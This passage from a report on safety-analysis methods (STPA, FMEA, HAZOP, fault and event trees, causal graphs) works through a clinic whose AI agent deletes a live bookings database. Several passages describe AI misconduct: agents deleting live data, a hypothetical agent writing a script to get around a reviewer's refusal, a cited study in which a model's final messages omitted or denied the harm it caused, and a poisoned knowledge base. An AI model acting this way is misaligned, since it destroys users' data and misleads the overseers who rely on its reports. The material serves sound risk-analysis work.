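The agent's picture can be wrong for several reasons. The label may be false (W). The agent may read today's bookings but mistake them for test data. A report on which databases are in use may arrive after the deletion, or the clinic may not produce one. Correcting every label would remove only the first of these causes, so the clinic's graph may need arrows into M from causes other than W.

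*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives a similar case from spaceflight. A lander's computer shut down its thrusters in mid-air because vibration in the unfolding legs had produced a signal that the craft had touched down. The handbook describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander this way, with the craft still 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected such false signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. Much like the clinic's agent, the computer responded correctly to a wrong signal.

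Other loss scenarios begin with an acceptable order that isn't carried out correctly. The order may not arrive, or the equipment may not respond or may respond incorrectly. For example, the agent might order the deletion of a genuine test database, but the storage system erases the whole volume, including the bookings. Or staff might order a restore, but the backup doesn't respond (U). An analyst who asked only why the agent ordered the deletion wouldn't discover either problem.

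Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes, such as "wrong label" and "untested backup", instead of writing out whole scenarios. Such a list hides how causes work together. In the clinic, one wrong label could mislead both the agent and the reviewer. To cover deliberate attacks, the analyst also asks at each point how an adversary could cause this.

This step relies more on imagination than the others. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal procedure for it. Its goals include helping newcomers who get stuck and letting reviewers find gaps in a set of scenarios.

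### STPA for AI systems

STPA comes from industries such as aviation, where people largely agree on what an accident is. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies it to three systems to examine whether it also works for AI, and turns the lessons into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), first published in October 2024.

One system was a linear regression model that a Dutch hospital was developing to warn doctors of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. Another used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third was a group of text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. For the sepsis model, the lead author had a meeting with the developers and used a published article. For the insulin system, she met monthly with two researchers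 over eight months. For the image models, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. She then carried out the STPA steps, checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and had her co-authors review the results.

PHASE changes each of the four steps. In the first, it considers a wider range of losses, including lost creativity and diversity in the storyboard analysis and lost privacy in the sepsis analysis. It also draws system boundaries around activities such as collecting data, building the model and using it. Developers can control these activities but have little direct control over what a model learns. One hazard in the sepsis analysis was that the training data might include measurements taken only because doctors already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to recognise the doctors' suspicion, which would be no use as an early warning.

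PHASE allows a component's role in the control structure to differ between settings. The sepsis model's official role is to advise doctors, but if the hospital requires them to act on its alarms, the model controls them. Similarly, if the clinic's manager tells the reviewer to approve any deletion that the agent marks as routine, the agent in effect decides which deletions go ahead, and the diagram should show this.

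Rismani and colleagues found that the third step needed the least change. They sorted the unsafe orders into malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and poor coordination. In the insulin case, the pump might release too little. In the storyboard case, a developer might set a safety filter's threshold badly, or a team might receive incomplete safety requirements.

PHASE adds changes in the AI system over time to the loss scenarios. Retraining, an update or a new use can make old safeguards inadequate even though nothing has broken. Suppose an update lets the clinic's agent search for unused databases on its own. The reviewer's checklist may still be written for databases chosen by a person, so nobody checks the agent's choice.

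In the case studies, analysing the model and its users together brought the clearest benefit. Even if the sepsis model showed acceptable accuracy when tested alone, a doctor who misunderstood or overtrusted its alarms could still misdiagnose a baby. Rismani and colleagues also repeatedly found missing feedback between teams. For example, model developers who used a dataset that another group had assembled earlier had no way to report problems to that group.

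These results show that a trained analyst can apply STPA to three different AI systems. The study doesn't measure whether a second analyst would find the same hazards, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's views affect the outcome. They recommend that several analysts work separately and then compare the hazards they found. The hospital was running the sepsis model in the background without doctors acting on it, so the analysis of its clinical use is hypothetical. None of the three systems was an AI agent with general-purpose tools, although researchers have since applied STPA to an agent that manages a calendar.

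### Failure modes and priority numbers

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each one, the analyst asks how it could fail, what the failure would do to the rest of the system and how anyone would notice. Engineers have used the method since the 1940s. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 (worst) on severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and start with the failures that have the highest numbers.

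The clinic might compare the wrong label with a less serious fault, slow synchronisation between its website and its database.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The live database has the label "test" | The agent may delete the bookings | 9 | 2 | 8 | 9 × 2 × 8 = 144 |
| New bookings reach the database late | Reception offers a slot that someone has already taken | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 |

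The wrong label is not necessarily twice as risky, because the scores are ordinal. They rank failures without showing how far apart they are. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad, although multiplying the scores treats it as if it were.

Suppose an occurrence score of 2 means once in ten years and a score of 6 means once a month. The slow synchronisation then happens 120 times as often as the wrong label, but its score is only three times as high. If we replace the occurrence scores with yearly frequencies, the wrong label gets 9 × 0.1 × 8 = 7.2 and the slow synchronisation gets 3 × 12 × 4 = 144, which reverses their order. A realistic measure of severity could reverse it again, since missing dialysis may be thousands of times worse than having to choose another slot. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the numbers on the scales are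 spaced.

A small disagreement about one score can also change the ranking. If a colleague gives the wrong label an occurrence score of 1 instead of 2, its priority number falls from 144 to 72 and the two failures tie. Very different failures can also share a number. A trivial fault that happens constantly and is hard to detect could score 2 × 9 × 8, which is also 144. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different results. The clinic would do better to keep the three scores separate and look at the most severe failures first, whatever their priority numbers.

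Another weakness is that FMEA usually considers one failure at a time. Losing either the database or its backups looks tolerable if the clinic still has the other. When both are on the same volume (S), one deletion destroys both. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem with an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's system for clearing smoke.

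FMEA is of little use for analysing the AI model itself. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that analysts can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The clinic's FMEA would probably have a single row for the agent, "gives a wrong command", with little basis for its scores. The method is more useful for disks, network links and backup jobs, which fail in familiar ways and leave records.

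A slide from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, assigns FMEA to behaviour that is unreliable but not unsafe, such as the slow synchronisation. It assigns STPA to unsafe behaviour, whether or not it is also unreliable. An agent that consistently obeys a wrong label would therefore fall under STPA alone, but the FMEA above also included the wrong label, so the two methods overlap more than the slide suggests.

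### HAZOP guide words

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for their plants. It starts from the intention behind each step of a process, such as "on Sunday night, the agent deletes the test databases". A team then applies a set of guide words to each step, and each word suggests a way in which reality could deviate from the intention.

| Guide word | Possible deviation |
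|---|---|
| No | The agent deletes nothing, the storage fills up and the clinic can't save new bookings |
| More | The agent deletes the test databases and several others |
| As well as | The deletion also erases the backups on the same volume |
| Part of | The agent deletes a test database but not its automatic reminders, so patients receive messages about appointments that don't exist |
| Reverse | The agent copies old test data into the live database |
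| Other than | The agent deletes the live database instead |
| Late | The clean-up is still running when the clinic opens on Monday |

Guide words are quick to apply and can help a team find causes that nobody had in mind. "As well as" leads the team to S. "Reverse" leads to a new way of losing the bookings, in which the agent overwrites the live records without deleting any.

HAZOP's questions resemble those of STPA, but a HAZOP team compares events with the design intention, while analysts using STPA compare them with the hazards. This matters if the intention is wrong. For example, suppose a rule requires an agent to delete any database that nobody has opened for 90 days, and one autumn the agent deletes the bookings for the yearly flu clinic. A HAZOP team might see no deviation, because the agent followed the rule. In STPA, the delete command is unsafe because it destroys bookings that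 the clinic needs. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that a system's specified functions are safe.

HAZOP suits procedures with clear steps, such as a nightly clean-up or a move to a new database. It depends on the people who run the procedure taking part, because they know which deviations have nearly happened before.

### Capabilities, knowledge and permissions

The developer of the model in the clinic's agent can't see how the clinic is set up, so it needs a method that starts from the AI system. Wisakanto and colleagues propose "aspect-oriented hazard analysis", which uses a taxonomy of the system's properties and the places where harm can occur. The taxonomy's four top categories are easy to fill in for the clinic's agent.

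| Category | Meaning | Examples for the clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Tasks the system can perform | Planning a clean-up, writing scripts |
| Domain knowledge | Subjects it knows about | How databases and backup software work |
| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act | Permission to delete, access to the storage volume |
| Impact domains | Areas of life where harm can occur | Patients' health, privacy |

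Below these, the taxonomy has four more levels, which narrow to individual hazards. Under "impact domains", for instance, an assessor can go to individuals, then to people's bodies, and eventually to a failure of emergency services that AI has caused or made worse. Wisakanto and colleagues mean the upper levels to be comprehensive, but the individual hazards are only examples, so assessors have to add those that fit their own system. They can draw on incident databases, expert reports and catalogues from other fields, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of techniques that hackers use.

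"Hazard" has a looser meaning here than in STPA. Wisakanto and colleagues apply it, for example, to an AI system's misuse of its privileges, which would count as an unsafe control action or part of a loss scenario in STPA. Before merging the two lists, the clinic should sort out which entries describe states of the whole system and which describe their causes.

In bottleneck analysis, one of the techniques for searching the taxonomy, analysts take a single aspect and ask what harm would become possible at its highest plausible level. Another technique separates harms from incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from harms from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. An incompetent clinic agent might fail to detect that a supposed test database is receiving new bookings. A competent one, told to cut storage costs, might find and delete every duplicate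 of the bookings. It would have done its job well, but a single disk failure would then leave the clinic with no copy.

The two can also combine. Wisakanto and colleagues note that AI systems can be excellent at planning yet miss side effects. An agent that is good at finding every copy of a database but bad at judging which database matters could do more damage than one bad at both.

Common measures such as accuracy and robustness mainly detect incompetence, because testers compare a system's output with a known goal. Harm from competence is harder to test for, since the system may meet every written goal and still cause it. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms in advanced AI, though this is a judgement and not a measurement. The clinic's original accident looks more like incompetence, but the researchers' expectation is still a good reason to check each capability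 for both kinds of harm.

A third technique looks for aspects that are dangerous in combination. At the clinic, permission to delete either the live database or its backups is tolerable if the agent can't delete the other. An agent with both permissions can leave the clinic with nothing to restore. A review that approved each permission separately could miss this. A combination may also worsen an existing risk or change its nature. For example, an agent that can also write scripts could repeat one mistaken deletion across every database it has access to.

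Twenty aspects form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors examine pairs, but for larger groups they recommend working from known and imagined threats instead of trying every combination. In their example of a group of three, advanced reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system could together allow sophisticated planning of attacks.

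They deliberately favour breadth over depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This makes sense for a developer whose model will have thousands of uses. But Murray and colleagues' concern that the choice of scenarios could be overwhelming also applies, and a clinic with one agent and one database would spend much of its time ruling scenarios out. A general taxonomy is also unlikely to reveal that the clinic's backups are on the same volume as its database, unless an assessor looks closely at the agent's surroundings.

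### How the methods compare

Most of the comparative evidence concerns STPA and comes from people who use or promote it. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, say that many evaluations have compared it with fault trees and event trees (two kinds of diagram for arranging events), HAZOP and a version of FMEA. They say that in all of these evaluations STPA found every scenario the other methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. For details, they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops.

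A longer list of scenarios isn't always better, because the extra scenarios may be trivial. The most convincing tests use systems that have already had an accident the analysts don't know about, because their findings can be checked against the known cause. Leveson and Thomas report that in some of these tests only STPA identified the cause.

Kim's *STPA to Subsea* describes a trial in which Japan's space agency, JAXA, applied STPA to an uncrewed spacecraft. STPA found everything in the fault tree analysis, as well as scenarios involving design flaws, software errors and interactions between parts. Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on text-to-image models. They found that STPA identified sources of harm in a more structured way and took more account of context, such as how a company organises its development work.

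The clinic can therefore reasonably expect STPA to find causes that an FMEA would miss, especially those involving software and people. It has less reason to expect STPA to be quick or easy. The PHASE guideline suggests four or five orders for a first diagram and two to five scenarios for each unsafe order. If each of five orders were unsafe in all four ways, the analyst would have to write 40 to 100 scenarios for 20 unsafe orders. Rismani and colleagues list the time and expertise required among PHASE's limitations. None of these comparisons included aspect-oriented analysis, so its entries in the table are inferred from how the method works.

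| Method | Finds | Tends to miss | Cost | Best use at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA, including PHASE | Unsafe orders, missing feedback, harm without any broken part | Circumstances the analyst doesn't know about, informal influence between people | High: needs training and knowledge of the whole system, and produces many scenarios | The agent's power to delete and the reviewer's role |
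| FMEA | Failures of single parts and their effects | Combinations of failures, harm when every part works | Moderate: grows with the number of parts | Disks, network links and backup jobs |
| HAZOP | Deviations from a planned procedure | Harm when the plan itself is wrong | Moderate: takes up the time of a whole team | The nightly clean-up and moves to a new database |
| Aspect-oriented analysis | Harm from skilled performance, dangerous pairs of capabilities and permissions | Details of a particular workplace | High: many aspects and pairs to examine | The developer's assessment before release, and the clinic's choice of permissions |

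## Ordering events with fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams

Engineers use fault trees and event trees to work out whether any one cause is enough to make the clinic's patients miss treatment or whether several have to coincide, which a list of hazards and their causes doesn't show. A fault tree starts from the harm and traces its causes backward, while an event tree starts from an event such as the agent's deletion order and traces its consequences forward.

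### Backward from missed treatment

The analyst writes the harm at the top of the fault tree and asks what would directly cause it. The answers go on the line below, and the analyst asks the same question about each, stopping at events that need no further explanation. A gate connects each event to its causes. Under an AND gate, all the causes have to occur, and under an OR gate, one is enough. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the example of two open valves in parallel pipes. The flow stops only if both valves fail, so their failures go under an AND gate. If the valves were one behind the other in a single pipe, either failure would stop the flow, so the gate would be an OR.

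The clinic's tree takes four steps:

1. Patients miss treatment (H) if the clinic has no usable copy of its bookings AND staff cannot rebuild them in time (N).
2. The clinic has no usable copy if the deletion of the live database goes ahead AND the backups are no help.
3. The deletion goes ahead if the agent orders it (M) AND the reviewer would approve it (G).
4. The backups are no help if they sit on the same volume (S) OR they will not restore (U).

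Putting these together gives

H = M and G and (S or U) and N

The formula needs its brackets because "and" conventionally comes before "or". Without them it would mean "(M and G and S) or (U and N)", and patients would miss treatment whenever the backups were faulty and the staff slow, even if nobody had deleted anything. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, but they join its four branches with one AND and two ORs and no brackets, which leaves it ambiguous. By the usual convention, their tree would mean that a platform's recommendation algorithm could destabilise the election without any convincing fakes, which is probably not what they intended.

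The formula also gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of events that together suffice for the harm. Since S and U are alternatives, the analyst can write out one version of the formula for each:

H = (M and G and S and N) or (M and G and U and N)

The minimal cut sets are therefore {M, G, S, N} and {M, G, U, N}. If only the events in one of these sets occur, removing any one of them prevents the harm. All five events together also suffice, but that set isn't minimal because the harm would still occur without S or without U. H is true in only three of the 32 combinations of true and false for the five statements, those in which M, G and N are true along with S, U or both. Moving the backups to a separate volume would eliminate only the first set.

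This tree covers only pathways that start with the agent's order. To include disk failure, the analyst would put it beside "M and G" under an OR gate, which adds the cut sets {disk failure, S, N} and {disk failure, U, N}. Each has three events instead of four because the reviewer's decision does not apply to a disk failure.

### Forward from the deletion order

An event tree begins with the agent's order and splits at each barrier, depending on whether it holds. The clinic has three barriers: the reviewer, the backups and the staff's ability to rebuild the bookings.

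| Reviewer | Backups | Staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Not needed | Not needed | The database survives |
| Approves | Restore | Not needed | The booking system is down for a while |
| Approves | No help (S or U) | Rebuild in time | Staff lose their weekend and the clinic pays overtime |
| Approves | No help (S or U) | Too late (N) | Patients miss treatment |

Three barriers that each hold or fail could produce eight paths, but only four are needed here because once one barrier holds, the later ones don't matter. The fault tree covers only the last row. The other rows describe near misses, and a clinic whose case matches the third row learns that two of its three barriers failed.

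Analysts often use the two trees together. As Touzet and colleagues explain, the event tree shows what follows from the first event, and a fault tree shows how each safety system could fail. In the clinic's event tree, "no help" is a single branch, and the small fault tree "S or U" shows how it can happen.

Lewis and colleagues regard fault trees and event trees as different ways of selecting a manageable part of the same network. A real reactor may have billions of possible paths from first event to final outcome, too many to examine. They call it "feckless" to argue over which method is better, since the choice depends on the available data, the time and the purpose.

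Partial failure is hard to represent in either kind of tree. Lewis and colleagues point out that a valve can be open, closed or leaking, and that fires vary in how serious they are and how soon someone puts them out. Similarly, the clinic's staff might rebuild the dialysis bookings in time but not the check-up bookings. The analyst can set a cut-off for "in time" or give each group of patients its own tree, but the yes-or-no answers still leave out some detail.

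### Joining the trees in a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram puts a critical event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. It also shows preventive barriers on the left, which are meant to stop the critical event, and mitigating barriers on the right, which limit the harm if it happens. The clinic might choose "the deletion of the live database goes ahead" as its critical event.

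| Barrier | Type | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regular check of labels against actual use | Preventive | Nobody notices that the live database says "test" (W) |
| Limits on what the agent may delete | Preventive | The limits don't cover the live database |
| Human review of deletions | Preventive | The reviewer would approve (G) |
| Backups | Mitigating | They share the volume (S) or will not restore (U) |
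| A practised procedure for rebuilding the bookings | Mitigating | Staff finish too late (N) |

Whether a barrier is preventive or mitigating depends on the choice of critical event. If the clinic chose "no usable copy of the bookings" instead, its backups would move to the left of the diagram and count as preventive. Two analysts can therefore agree on all the facts about a clinic and still count different numbers of preventive barriers, so they should compare their critical events before comparing their counts.

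A bow-tie can also make a system look safer than it is, because barriers drawn in a row appear to give separate protection. Analysts usually calculate the probability of an AND gate by multiplying the probabilities of its inputs, which is correct only if the inputs are independent. In the clinic's formula, M and G are separate events, but if the reviewer's approval screen shows the same wrong label that misled the agent, W makes both more likely. The reviewer is then most likely to approve a bad deletion on the occasions when the agent orders one, so multiplying the overall probabilities of M and G gives too low a result.

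An analyst can write W into the tree twice, once under M and once under G. If the label always misled both the agent and the reviewer, the tree would have the cut sets {W, S, N} and {W, U, N}, and the reviewer would add no protection against a wrong label. In reality, the label only makes each mistake more likely, and a plain AND or OR gate can't express that. The original formula is still correct about which events suffice for the harm, but it doesn't show how often they occur together.

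### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The idea of calculating a disaster's probability from a chain of smaller events predates the Reactor Safety Study. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history named after the study's report number, describes an earlier attempt at the Hanford plutonium-production reactors. In 1953 the head of statistics for General Electric, which ran the reactors, proposed examining each malfunction and mistake in a chain and combining the results. Within eight months the company had concluded that it couldn't get realistic figures. Its engineers had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and neither they nor the statisticians understood both reactors and statistics.

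Fault trees came to the nuclear industry from aerospace, where engineers had used them on the Minuteman missile. NASA adopted them in the 1960s but began to back away from them because the results were so uncertain. The Reactor Safety Study, which began in 1972, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees together, according to Jackson and colleagues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the project from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power. Some of the older agency's officials wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's own historian. The study's summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified.

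After strong criticism, the NRC appointed Lewis's review group in 1977, which included critics of the study, defenders and newcomers. The group couldn't tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but was certain that the study understated the uncertainty. For example, poor treatment of common causes, which can disable several safety systems at once, pushed the estimate down, while giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident pushed it up. The group was also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed, and it found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders couldn't check them properly.

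*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* covers this review and one by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and is more favourable to the study. It found that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, which would make reactors safer than the study claimed. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so both reviews found the study overconfident.

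Despite their criticisms, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and recommended wider use, although one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could establish with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience alone could show. The group also thought that analysts could use the trees to study the structure of accidents even without enough data for probabilities, and that in such cases they should state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressed to quantify what they can't. The study had already identified a problem with a check valve as the largest contributor to the probability of a core melt in one type of reactor, and engineers had dealt with it by the time the group reported.

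In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and told its staff to be cautious with the method. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to meltdown risk, and both helped cause the accident. Official inquiries then called for more risk assessment. The tree analysis had identified the right kinds of accident even though its probabilities were unreliable, which is encouraging for AI, where data are even scarcer. But the Lewis group warned that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, so analysts can only try to show that what they left out adds little to the risk.

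### Pathways for AI systems

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt these methods to AI by dividing a pathway into six elements. Their example is an AI assistant that looks up information in a knowledge base to which someone has added a misleading document. The clinic's accident fits the same pattern.

| Element | Poisoned knowledge base | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect: a capability, knowledge or permission | The assistant can add outside documents to its knowledge base | The agent has permission to delete databases |
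| Hazard close to the source | Someone can plant a misleading document | The agent can order the deletion of the live database |
| Intermediate steps | The assistant processes and stores the document | The reviewer approves the deletion |
| Propagation operator: how the risk spreads or changes | A routine query retrieves the document, and the assistant acts on it | The deletion spreads to backups on the same volume |
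| Hazard close to the harm | The assistant sends private data to the wrong person | The clinic has no usable copy of its bookings |
| Terminal aspect: where the harm occurs | Privacy | Patients' health |

An analyst can trace such a pathway forward with tools such as event trees, or backward with tools such as fault trees. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend doing both, because starting from real harms can reveal pathways that the forward search missed.

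Propagation operators describe effects that AND and OR gates don't express well. For instance, small biases in automated diagnoses can add up as more patients pass through a system, then spread as other hospitals adopt similar models. But the six elements don't include gates. The clinic's column lists the shared volume but doesn't show that a failed restore would have the same effect, so the clinic still needs the fault tree to find its second cut set.

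Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that an AI system can create failure paths that aren't in the diagram. A valve can fail in unexpected ways too, but an AI agent can look for another route when someone blocks its first. In the clinic's event tree, the database survives if the reviewer refuses the deletion. But an agent told to free up storage might respond to the refusal by writing a script that overwrites the records, an action that doesn't need approval.

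Some published AI pathways have large gaps between their steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* draws a flowchart of one example scenario for each of six risks. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI systems with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. In the scenario, capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from their jobs, so they can no longer afford basic necessities.

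The last step doesn't follow from the one before it. People without jobs can afford necessities if they have savings, own shares in the companies that use AI, or receive enough support from the state. A fault tree would put "people lose their jobs" and "they have no other sufficient income" under an AND gate. The paper recommends making sure that people's needs are met, so it includes this barrier as a remedy, but it doesn't include the barrier's failure as a condition for the harm. The pathway also omits a step between poverty and the loss of autonomy. The paper presents each pathway as a single example, and an analyst would have to add the missing conditions before estimating anything.

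Cybersecurity has an advantage because analysts can take their steps from a shared list. MITRE ATT&CK groups hackers' techniques by the purpose they serve in an attack. "Phishing", for example, comes under "Initial Access". Jackson and colleagues describe models that use ATT&CK to break AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps and then estimate how much AI improves the chance of success at each one. If two groups use the same steps, they can compare their models and reuse parts of them. Analysts working from a shared list are also less likely to skip a stage by accident.

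According to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent exists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation or loss of control. Analysts in those fields have to invent their own steps, so two models of the same risk may be hard to compare. The clinic has the same problem because its agent made a mistake, and ATT&CK describes attacks. ATT&CK also describes the methods of human attackers, and Jackson and colleagues caution that such frameworks don't account for AI systems acting as attackers.

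### Accidents without a chain of failures

Leveson, one of STPA's developers, objects to treating accidents as chains of failures, because many come from interactions between parts that all work as designed, like the rental cars that disabled themselves on the ferry. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can interact in unforeseen ways and cause a disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses his argument to distinguish linear from non-linear risks. It recommends STPA for non-linear risks and classes gradual loss of control as one of them, even though it describes that scenario as a simple sequence.

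The objection is weaker against the diagrams themselves. The events in a fault tree don't have to be failures. For example, M is true when the agent obeys a wrong label as its instructions require. An analyst could draw the ferry accident with a single AND gate joining two conditions: the device reacts to movement when the engine is off, and the ferry moves the cars with their engines off. Lewis and colleagues made a similar point in 1978 when they rejected the claim that the trees were fundamentally flawed and called the method "just an implementation of logic". But someone has to think of the ferry before drawing the tree, and a list of the car's parts wouldn't suggest it.

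Touzet and colleagues recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for unsafe interactions and trees for causal sequences, and note that analysts of complex systems often use several techniques together. In their STPA example, a company checks a language model's outputs with an automated filter and a human override. The filter approves a disguised request for dangerous biological instructions while the override is delayed. STPA identifies the unsafe approval, and a fault tree can then show that the harm requires both the approval and the delay.

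Applying STPA to the clinic showed that the agent might delete an old database before all the bookings had reached the new one. The original tree leaves this case out because it doesn't involve a wrong label. The analyst can add the early deletion beside M under an OR gate. The reviewer and the backups are still relevant barriers, but N has to change. Staff notice at once when the whole database disappears, but a new database with a few bookings missing looks normal. N therefore needs its own OR gate, because it can occur if nobody notices the missing bookings in time or if the rebuilding takes too long.

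Combining the methods still leaves some difficulties. Suppose the clinic cuts its budget. The reviewer has less time for each request, nobody runs restore drills, and fewer staff know how to rebuild the bookings. G, U and N all become more likely, although nothing has broken and the tree hasn't changed. An analyst using STPA could find the manager's decision to cut the budget, but the tree has no good place for it, because the cut is a common cause of three events that the tree treats as separate and doesn't suffice for the harm by itself. A tree also can't contain a loop, as when each uneventful approval makes the reviewer a little less careful with the next.

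## Turning event chains into causal graphs and equations

Unlike the clinic's fault tree, a causal graph can show that the wrong label makes both the agent's mistake and the reviewer's mistake more likely without guaranteeing either. To build the graph, the analyst defines each variable, draws an arrow for each direct cause, adds common causes and writes an equation for each variable. The agent's choice takes more thought to model than a disk failure, because an agent may choose differently when its situation changes.

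### Defining the variables

Two people who examine the same clean-up task should record the same value for every variable. Some of the clinic's statements don't meet this standard yet. For example, U combines the fact that nobody has tested the backups with the fact that they will not restore. If a backup passed a drill last year but has since become corrupted, one person might record U as true and another as false. Only whether the backup would restore matters to patients, so U should be true whenever the latest backup would not restore, even if someone has tested it.

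N needs a deadline, so the clinic could count it as true if staff would take more than 24 hours to rebuild the coming week's bookings. Like G, N then describes what people would do, so it has a value even on nights when the bookings are safe. H needs a rule about which missed appointments count, since patients also miss them because of illness or traffic. The clinic could count only appointments that were in the database when the task began and that staff could no longer see on the day of the appointment.

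To determine M, the clinic should read the storage system's command log rather than rely on the agent's account. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported accidents and attacks involving AI agents and ran current models on them. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm. The researchers therefore used code to inspect the files and databases after each session.

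Two language models also classified 253 incidents independently and disagreed about 134 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was lowest on whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm. A clinic can run a similar check by asking two people to fill in the seven values for the same ten tasks. Where their answers differ, the definition probably needs work.

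### Drawing the arrows

The analyst draws an arrow from X to Y if changing X from outside could change Y while every variable other than X and Y is held fixed. Changing the label could change what the agent orders, so there is an arrow from W to M. There is no arrow from W to H, because the label makes no further difference to patients once M, G, S, U and N are fixed.

There is no arrow from M to G either, although the order comes before the approval in the story. G is what the reviewer would decide if asked, and the agent's order doesn't change that. An analyst who simply turned the sequence of events into arrows would wrongly add one from M to G.

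Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the analyst added the variable "the clinic has no usable copy of its bookings", M, G, S and U would point to it, and only that variable and N would point to H.

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow allows any amount of influence, however small.

The analyst then looks for common causes by asking, for each pair of variables, what could influence both. The label influences M and G, because the reviewer's approval screen also shows the word "test". A budget cut could influence G, U and N, and the analyst can add it to the graph as a variable with an arrow to each. The clinic's illustrative numbers rest on the assumptions that no such cut has happened and that S, U and N are independent. Richens and colleagues assume more generally that the unmodelled influences on different variables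 are independent, which is called causal sufficiency.

An experiment can test some arrows. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The report blamed the fact that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Wang and colleagues built an offline copy of the situation and a control that differed only in this respect, with a temporary database for the agent's tests. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The effect they were estimating is

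P(harm | do(blamed cause present)) − P(harm | do(blamed cause absent))

Across the 108 reconstructions, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the blamed cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. But the software around a model can also matter. When two of the models ran inside commercial coding products, both asked for permission in the Replit case and neither deleted anything in three sessions. In seven of the reconstructions that produced harm, no control passed the check that it differed only in the blamed cause, so other differences may explain some of the measured effect.

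The clinic could test the arrow from W to M the same way, using two copies of a database that differ only in their labels. It could test the arrow from W to G by showing the reviewer the same requests with different labels.

Software can also try to learn the arrows from data, but its failures may be hard to notice. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) studies models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. It corrects the paper's first version, in which the graph the model learned had no arrows in any run.

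### Writing the equations

Each variable gets an equation of the form X = f(parents, noise). The parents are its direct causes in the graph, and the noise stands for everything else that affects it. For M, the noise can be a random number e between 0 and 1:

- If W = 1, then M = 1 when e is below 0.9.
- If W = 0, then M = 1 when e is below 0.001.

Part of this noise comes from the AI model, which can act differently in identical circumstances. Wang and colleagues reran the same model five times at the first harmful step of each of 208 sessions. In 14 sessions, the model seldom or never repeated the harmful action.

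The clinic's full set of illustrative values, per task, is as follows.

| Variable | Direct causes | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| W: wrong label | None in the graph | 0.01 |
| M: agent orders the deletion | W | 0.9 if W, 0.001 if not |
| G: reviewer would approve | W | 0.8 if W, 0.1 if not |
| S: backups on the same volume | None in the graph | 0.1 |
| U: backups will not restore | None in the graph | 0.1 |
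| N: staff cannot rebuild in time | None in the graph | 0.5 |
| H: patients miss treatment | M, G, S, U, N | 1 if M and G and (S or U) and N, otherwise 0 |

H has no noise because its equation covers only this one pathway. To include disk failures, the analyst would add another parent.

Once the label is known, M and G are independent, so the analyst can multiply their probabilities for each state of the label and add the results:

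P(M and G) = 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0072 + 0.000099 = 0.007299

The backups are no help unless both S and U are false, so

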